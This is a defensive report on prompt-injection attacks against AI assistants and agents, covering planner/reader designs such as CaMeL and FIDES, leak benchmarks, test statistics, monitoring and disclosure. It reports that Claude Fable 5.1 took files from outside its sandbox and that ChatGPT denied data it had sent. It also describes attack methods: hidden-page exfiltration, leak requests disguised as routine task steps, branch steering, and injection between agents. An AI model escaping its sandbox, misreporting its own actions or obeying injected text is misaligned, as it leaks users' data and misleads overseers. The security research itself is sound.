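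Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder still to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote a program covering every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice or a page that failed to load. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, the protected version completed 28 percent at the first attempt. The paper's headline figure of 57 percent counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded.

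Their version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step.

Other systems extend the same ideas. *SPA* (2026) applies labels and advance planning to agents that handle a series of requests, and *Flowsh* (2026) applies labels to an agent's command shell. *PlanGuard* (2026) compares each action with those an isolated planner expected, and reports that no attacks succeeded on a different benchmark, InjecAgent.

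### Who writes the labels and policies

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that someone has to write and update its security policies, and that users may tire of its questions. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence that didn't rely on more AI, but he was also nervous about asking ordinary users to think about policies. Tallam and Miller expect large companies with hundreds of connected services to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend using a shared policy language and reserving full checks for actions such as payments and outgoing email.

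Microsoft has tried to move this work from users to the people who build agents and tools. On 20 May 2026 it released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes how a developer labels each data source once and states what each tool will accept. The software carries the labels along automatically. A developer can set it to block calls that break a policy or to ask a person to review them.

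If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats its results as trusted and public, which is an unsafe default. For the support assistant, a missing label on the ticket tool would make the software trust every customer's text, and a missing label on the billing tool would let the assistant post private records. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. Until the default changes, a reviewer should check that every tool has a label.

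Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add optional labels to GitHub's MCP server. An experimental setting in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant for the command line, can enforce policies based on these labels, though only for selected tools. The server labels material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private repositories as private and trusted. Labeling all private material as trusted would be wrong for a company that copies customers' bug reports into a private repository, as some companies copy Zendesk requests into Jira.

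For services that supply no labels, Microsoft suggests inferring them from the descriptions that MCP tools already carry, such as whether a tool only reads data. This takes little work but relies on the tool's maker to describe it accurately. Microsoft plans to propose adding labels and policies to MCP.

### Wrong answers and small leaks

None of these designs guarantees that the assistant's answer is true. An injected email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary or leave out a complaint, and the labels won't correct this. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes this limit. When the plan is fixed, an injection can't add a tool call, but it can produce a wrong answer that the plan then uses.

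Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could prevent untrusted text from influencing a message's contents as well as the decision to send it, but the assistant then couldn't send anyone a summary of a stranger's email. Tallam and Miller would instead screen finished answers for suspicious instructions, which again relies on a detector, with the usual weaknesses.

A false answer can also send a program down the wrong branch, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their tests, a misleading advertisement could get a screen-reading agent to click it because the program already included a step for closing pop-ups. Extra checks by other models didn't reliably stop this. CaMeL's usual policies are hard to apply here, since a click at a point on the screen could trigger almost any action.

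Small amounts of private data can still escape through the assistant's choice of actions. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove covers data copied into a tool call, but not what an outsider could infer from which calls the assistant makes. For example, if a program takes one public action when a private value is 1 and another when it is 0, an observer can tell the value from the action, even though the value itself is never sent. Ayush Paul's link-choosing attack on Claude worked on the same principle. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting how often a program can repeat an action when the number of repetitions depends on private data.

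These systems also trust the user's request, even if the user copied it from somewhere else. If CaMeL's planning model had received the prompt that an employee pasted into Claude Code in Anthropic's internal exercise, it could have written a program that stole the credentials. A policy on who may receive the credentials could still have blocked the theft, provided the policy also applied to requests from the user.

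### When one agent passes text to another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, with one giving instructions to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantees can fail in this arrangement even if every agent uses CaMeL. The first agent treats a database record as untrusted data, but then copies it into a written request to a second agent. The second agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so an injection in the record can change the second agent's plan.

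The fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instructions, and the data keeps its labels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest with the strongest models.

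The difference between 0.2 percent and zero is small because few of the benchmark's attacks exploited the weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues also built an attack specifically to exploit this weakness, and it succeeded against three agents that each used CaMeL. A company that connects agents from different vendors should find out whether labels are kept when one agent passes a request to another. If they aren't, the receiving agent should treat the entire request as untrusted.

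## Testing the controls, monitoring use and handling reports

A well-designed control can still fail in the finished product. Claude Code's sandbox lost its network limits when the list of allowed domains was empty, and Atlassian's switch for turning off web search left Rovo able to open web pages. Testing can find such faults before an attacker does. Monitoring and a good process for handling outside reports help with those that testing misses.

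### Measuring what leaves the system

When a tester gives an assistant a page with hidden instructions, the assistant may send private data in a web request before it writes an ordinary summary of the page. A tester who reads only the summary may wrongly conclude that the attack failed.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened in a test system that ran entirely on local machines. One server hosted malicious web pages, and another recorded any stolen data it received. The agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, and had a fake secret in its context window. In every run, the user asked it only to summarise a page. The researchers varied where the instructions appeared on the page, whether the agent reached the page through redirects, and whether the agent was supposed to send the secret whole or in four pieces.

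Data reached the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88 percent (the paper's abstract gives 89). In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the visible answer was harmless, so checking only the answer would have missed them. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

Lan and colleagues then tested several defences against one simple attack, with 30 runs for each. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced the leak rate from 100 percent to 67 percent. Marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference alone, and combining the two measures reduced the rate to 57 percent. An allow-list of domains stopped every leak, even though the model tried to send the secret in all 30 runs.

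The results for their other filters are harder to interpret. When a filter checked web addresses for random-looking strings, the model made no attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such strings because of the monitoring, but they don't explain how the model could have detected a filter outside it. Another filter blocked addresses containing words such as "collect", which was in the test's own attack address, but an attacker could choose another word.

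The distinction between attempts and leaks is useful for any test. In a blocked attempt, the attack misled the model, but the control prevented the leak. If a tester records only leaks, a product with a weak model and a good allow-list gets the same score as one whose model ignored the attack, and the results don't show how much the first product relies on its allow-list.

The 88 percent figure comes from an experiment on one small model, so it is not an estimate for ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot. Those products use much larger models trained to resist injections, along with other safeguards. The researchers also made the attack easy by putting the secret in plain view and giving the model almost no standing instructions. They argue that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably, which is possible, but this experiment can't settle it.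 The finding about visible answers is more likely to apply to other assistants, because any assistant with a network tool can send data without mentioning it.

### AgentDojo's design and age

AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test CaMeL and FIDES, has more realistic tasks. It dates from 2024 and combines 97 ordinary tasks with various attacker goals to produce 629 attack cases. The injection is in something the agent is likely to read during the task, such as an email or a file. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and messages to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

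This design measures actions as well as text, and it shows when a defence stops attacks only by making the agent useless. But because a simulation has no real browser, chat service or document processor, it would not have revealed that Copilot's images loaded before the clean-up began, or that Slack's servers fetch links.

AgentDojo's age is a bigger problem for anyone judging a current product. The standard attacks have been public for about two years, so a model may have learned to recognise them without being able to resist new ones, as Ye and colleagues' tests suggest. Researchers can add new attacks, so a reviewer who sees a good score should ask which attacks the test used and when they were last updated.

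### How wording changed the result

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested how much an attack's success depends on its wording. Their agent had a fake secret and a rule against sending it anywhere except one trusted address. Its tools only recorded what the model tried to do. Each trial compared a harmless page with a hostile one, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent leaked the secret with the hostile page but not with the harmless one.

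In the first tests, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, resisted ten kinds of openly worded attack in all 200 trials. When the prompt presented the same leak as a routine part of the task, the model leaked the secret in 64 of 160 trials. Two of the eight versions of this disguised request worked every time. Leaks also rose sharply on four of the five other models.

When Rahman and Kim slightly reworded one successful attack in five ways, the success rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent across the versions. An attacker who tried three of these versions at random would have had a 96 percent chance of at least one working. Inventing an attack was much harder, as all 13 new approaches failed in 130 trials.

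The table shows how several defences performed against the reworded attacks.

| Defence | Leaks | What limits the result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list of destinations | None, by design | It also blocks legitimate requests to other sites |
| One model plans, another reads the page | 0 of 80 trials | The planning model did not need anything from the page |
| A rule against sending the secret "in any form" | 0 of 120 trials | Without that phrase, a list of forbidden actions allowed 49 percent |
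| Training with SecAlign | 32.5 percent | The same model did resist a standard injection in all 20 trials |
| A separate input channel for untrusted text | 38.8 percent | The difference from SecAlign may be chance |
| A filter that looks for the secret in outgoing data | All 20 trials with one disguise | It caught only the disguises its designers had anticipated |

The rule and the filter protected GPT-4o, while the planning, SecAlign and input-channel results come from a small Llama model that leaked in 21.2 percent of trials with no defence. SecAlign's higher rate doesn't prove that it made the model more likely to leak, because identical tests of GPT-4o differed by about 8 percentage points (64 leaks in one run and 51 in the next). But neither SecAlign's training nor the separate input channel came close to stopping the attack.

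Rahman and Kim also asked a separate model whether each page contained instructions to send a secret. It flagged all 80 hostile pages and none of the harmless ones. Because Rahman and Kim had told the model exactly what to look for, they treat this as the best result a detector could achieve.

They then tried hostile pages on ChatGPT itself, using their own account and another fake secret. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials. GPT-4o had leaked in up to 100 percent of trials with some of the same wordings when they tested it through OpenAI's API, without the rest of the ChatGPT product. Testing a model alone can therefore be very misleading about a product built on it.

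Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these trials why ChatGPT did better. It may have used a different model, filtered the pages or had stricter standing instructions. The two tests also measured different things. The API agent had a tool for sending data out, while the researchers tested ChatGPT without connectors and counted a leak only if the secret appeared in the reply. A similar check of replies missed 95 percent of the thefts in *Silent Egress*.

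### Injection results for current models

AI companies publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 lists no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

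Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the document, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so those results describe the model alone.

OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 percent of indirect injections and 99.99 percent of direct ones, in which the user is the attacker (Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one indirect attack in 35 therefore succeeded. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

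Readers can't use these results to rank the companies, because the companies used different tests. VentureBeat compared the documents for earlier models and found that each company reported different tests. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used Gray Swan's benchmark, an automated attack tool and its own browser test. OpenAI used an internal test of connectors for GPT-5.5. Google divided its safety information between a model card and a separate report.

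PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* ran the same attacks on models from all three companies. PromptArmor took long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in products. The table gives the results for four recent models.

| Model | Successful attacks | Margin of error (95 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4 percent | ±2.2 points |
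| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3 percent | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6 percent | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0 percent | ±4.2 points |

The margins of error are wide enough that the order of neighbouring models could change in another test, but the gap between these models and weaker ones is much clearer. Attacks succeeded half the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, and 91.4 percent of the time against Grok 4.5.

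PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from reporting high attack success rates. It also chose the attacks itself and tested the models, not the finished products, which may block data that a misled model tries to send. Even so, its results are a useful correction to the near-zero figures in the system cards. The best current models resist most attacks, but at least one attack in a new set still succeeded against each of them.

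### How many clean trials are enough

A test with no leaks doesn't prove that the leak rate is zero. Suppose an assistant leaks data with probability p each time it reads a hostile item. The chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95 percent upper bound, the tester looks for the value of p that would make this chance only 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For Rahman and Kim's 48 trials, the result is about 0.06. If ChatGPT leaked data in 6 percent of such trials, 48 trials in a row would still show no leak about one time in 20. Rahman and Kim give a higher bound, 7.4 percent, because they calculated a two-sided interval, which also sets a lower limit.

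A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of clean trials:

| Clean trials, with no leaks | 95 percent upper bound | Leaks at that rate from 10,000 hostile items |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6 percent | About 600 |
| 129 | 2.3 percent | About 230 |
| 300 | 1 percent | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | About 10 |

A tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a leak to bring the bound down to 0.1 percent. An assistant with that leak rate would still leak about ten times if it read 10,000 hostile items. An attacker can send that many emails cheaply and may need only one leaked password.

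Some failures are so rare that only a large test will find them. Anthropic reports that in one of thousands of trials during external testing, Claude Fable 5.1 obtained files from outside its sandbox by submitting code to a compiler that ran elsewhere. No attacker was involved. A test of 50 or 100 runs would probably have missed this failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what the assistant will face in use. Rahman and Kim's 48 trials used only four kinds of hostile page, and two of these accounted for 40 trials. Repeating a page shows how consistently the product resists it, but gives little evidence about pages nobody tried. If the four had been a random sample of everything attackers write, the same formula with n = 4 would give an upper bound of about 53 percent for the share of pages that could succeed. A tester with time for 3,000 trials will usually learn more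 from trying many different attacks than from repeating a few.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Even a large and varied test set is fixed, while an attacker can change an attack after seeing it fail. The average success rate across a test set also matters less to an attacker than the success rate of the best attack. In Rahman and Kim's experiment, the five rewritten versions succeeded 52 percent of the time on average, but an attacker needed only one that always worked.

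Vendors can imitate this kind of attacker. OpenAI tests its Atlas browser with an automated attacker that has access to the agent's private reasoning after each attempt. Real attackers don't have this access, so the automated one has a better chance of finding a weakness first. OpenAI reports that its attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps. The company also plans to test with techniques copied from real attacks.

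A company without such a system can still give its testers a fixed number of attempts, let them revise the attack after seeing each result, and report whether any attempt succeeded. Gray Swan's measure of success after 15 attempts is closer to this approach than a single-attempt score is. The company should then add successful attacks and reworded versions of them to its permanent test set, because a fix may work only against the original wording.

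Controls outside the model need a different kind of test. An allow-list should produce the same result for the same request, so repeating a test thousands of times adds little. The tester can skip the injection and send the forbidden tool call directly, as if an attacker had already misled the model. The important cases to test are an address that is on the list, one that isn't, a redirect from one to the other, a name lookup and an empty list.

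### Testing a whole product

The support assistant described above had 12 possible paths for data theft once the administrator had closed its sandbox's network. A tester can check each of them with made-up data:

1. Put a different fake secret in the internal documents and in the billing records, so that any leak reveals its source.
2. Submit hostile tickets from a test customer's account, and publish hostile web pages on a site the company controls.
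3. Ask the assistant to do ordinary work that involves reading them.
4. Look for the secrets in the web server's log, in the supplier's view of the shared channel and in the test customer's inbox.
5. Repeat the same work with harmless tickets and pages.

The last step shows whether the attack caused the leak and whether the controls interfere with normal work. The tester should keep watching for leaks after the conversation ends, since files generated by Copilot leaked data up to eight minutes later.

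The tests should use the same settings, connectors and apps as the real product. The company should repeat them whenever a vendor changes the model, a developer adds a tool or an administrator changes an allow-list.

### Marker values

Some attacks will get past any test, so the company also has to watch the assistant in use. An easy way to start is to plant marker values, which are fake secrets that no one has a legitimate reason to use, such as an invented customer in the billing records or a fake API key in a private document. If the invented customer's email address appears in an outgoing request, something has gone wrong.

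A monitor that searches only for a secret's exact value will miss some thefts. In *Silent Egress*, the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 97 percent of runs, but in only 26 percent when the secret was split into four pieces. Rahman and Kim's simplest filter, which looked for the exact secret, stopped every plain copy but none of the disguised ones.

A marker that raises an alarm when used, such as a fake key, avoids this problem. If an attacker tries to log in with the key, the service can alert the company no matter how the key got out. But the alarm comes after the theft, and only if the attacker takes that key and tries it. The key must never give access to anything real.

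### Logs that connect actions to what the assistant read

An investigator who finds a suspicious web request needs to know what led the assistant to make it. The software should therefore log every tool call with its full parameters and list everything that had entered the context window by then. For each item, the log should include the source, the author if known, and the time the assistant read it.

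The software has to compile this list because the model can't do so reliably. Slack AI's answer left out a citation, and ChatGPT denied sending data that its sandbox had just sent. A summary of the assistant's actions may also leave out what matters, as Copilot Cowork's record and Rovo's chat history did.

For the support assistant, a useful log entry would record that it read ticket 4127 from an outside customer, opened a billing record, and then sent that customer a reply. If the reply contained another customer's data, the investigator could start with the ticket, then search for other sessions that read it and might also have leaked data.

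Lan and colleagues propose automating part of this with labels that mark web content as untrusted and stay attached when it is used in tool calls, much as FIDES does. The system could then block the call, ask the user or record it for review. A log of what the assistant read is easier to add to an existing product, but it shows only what might have influenced an action. If the assistant had read 50 documents, the investigator would have to work out which one was responsible.

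These logs will contain private data, so companies should limit access to them and delete old entries on a schedule. The logs will also contain the attacker's text, so any other AI assistant that analyses them should treat them as untrusted content and have no way to send data out.

### Alerts on new destinations

An assistant with a narrow purpose usually sends data to only a few places. The company can record these during a trial period, then raise an alert when the assistant contacts a new domain, emails a new recipient or posts in a new channel. Lan and colleagues also recommend following redirects to their final destination, comparing requests within a session to find data sent in pieces, and limiting how many requests each session can make.

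They call network traffic a reliable signal because their 120 harmless runs produced no false alarms. But they were looking for requests to a known attacker's server, and the agent only had to summarise pages. An assistant that researches suppliers on the open web will routinely contact new sites. For that assistant, it might be more useful to trigger an alert only when the same session involves both a new destination and private data.

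An alert based only on the domain can miss data theft through an approved service, such as Anthropic's API or Bing. The monitor should also record which account receives an upload and how much data is sent, when the company can see this.

An alert usually comes after the request, so it may be better to hold the first request to a new destination until someone has checked it. If data has already left, the company should disconnect the affected tool, revoke its token and replace any exposed passwords or keys. It should also save a copy of the hostile item as evidence, then remove the item from the search index, shared folders and the assistant's memory. Otherwise, the next person who asks a similar question may trigger the attack again.

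### Evidence of real attacks

Researchers have repeatedly stolen data from commercial assistants in demonstrations, usually with test accounts and made-up secrets. There is much less public evidence of criminals doing the same. The published accounts of the Slack AI flaw, EchoLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak include no named victims.

PromptArmor based its benchmark on what it calls real-world attack chains, which its own researchers discovered. The attacks were real in the sense that they worked on commercial products, but criminals had not necessarily used them.

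The injection tools that Underhill reported in August 2026 suggest that criminals are becoming more interested, but a tool in development is evidence of intent rather than of a successful theft. Cross gives $5.89 million as the average cost of a breach caused by prompt injection and attributes the figure to IBM. The figure implies that some companies have suffered such breaches, but it doesn't show how many.

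The lack of known victims is also weak evidence that few exist, because these thefts are hard to detect afterwards. A company that keeps no record of what its assistant read and sent would have little chance of noticing a theft. For now, companies deciding how much to spend on these controls have good evidence that the attacks work but very little evidence of how often criminals use them.

### Reproducing a reported flaw

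Most of the flaws described here became known through reports from outside researchers. A company that receives such a report should first try to reproduce the attack with the same product, version, settings and content. A few failed attempts don't disprove the report, because the model may respond differently each time. If an attack works 10 percent of the time, there is a 59 percent chance that five attempts will all fail (0.9⁵), and it takes 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5 percent.

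Reviewers should also ask whether private data could reach someone who has no right to it, and treat the report as a security flaw if it could. That would have been better than the initial responses from Slack, which considered only permissions, and Anthropic, which treated uploads to a stranger's account as a model safety issue.

Reviewers should give the reporter a date for a decision and, if the fix will take time, tell customers about a temporary precaution. Researchers' waits before publishing have ranged from six days after PromptArmor's report to Slack to more than six months after BeyondTrust's report to AWS.

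### Checking sibling products

A flaw in one product often exists in others that share its code or design. Claude Cowork launched in January 2026 with the weakness that Rehberger had reported in Anthropic's chat app three months earlier. Before closing a report, the vendor should check the product's desktop, phone and developer versions and any other product that uses the same component.

The same attack can work on several vendors' products. SecurityWeek describes Comment and Control, a method that Aonan Guan and other researchers used to hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub through comments and other text on GitHub. A vendor that learns of such a method should test its own product against it without waiting for a report.

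Old logs are also worth checking. After Claude Fable 5.1 got files from outside its sandbox, the external testers searched their records and found that they had missed Fable 5 doing the same thing in the same test.

### Publishing an advisory

Once a fix is available, the vendor should publish an advisory, a notice that tells customers whether the flaw affected them. It should include:

- the name of every affected product, with version numbers
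- the dates when the flaw was present
- the settings that made a customer vulnerable
- the data that could have left, and where to look for signs of it
- the version that contains the fix, or a precaution if there is none

Customers need this even if the product updates itself, because an update only protects them from then on, and they may not know to check whether someone had already stolen their data.

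The two flaws in Claude Code's network filter led to a public dispute over this. Guan complained that Claude Code's users had received no warning about the first flaw, which involved empty allow-lists. When he reported the second, Anthropic marked his report as a duplicate. According to Guan, Anthropic gave that flaw no CVE number and did not mention it in the release notes.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it appreciated Guan's work but had already found and fixed the problem. It added the fix to the component's public code on 27 March 2026 and released it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan submitted his report on 3 April.

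These dates support Anthropic's decision to treat the report as a duplicate, and companies often find and fix flaws before an outsider reports them. But the dates don't resolve Guan's complaint about notice. By his account, the flaw had been present since 20 October, so customers had been exposed for more than five months. A change in a component's public code doesn't warn them, but an attacker following that code could have seen the fix four days before customers received it.

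Anthropic names 2.1.88 as the safe version, while Guan says the flaw lasted until 2.1.90. An advisory could have resolved the disagreement and specified which months of network logs customers should check. Until one does, a cautious administrator should require at least version 2.1.90 and review connections made from the sandbox since October 2025.
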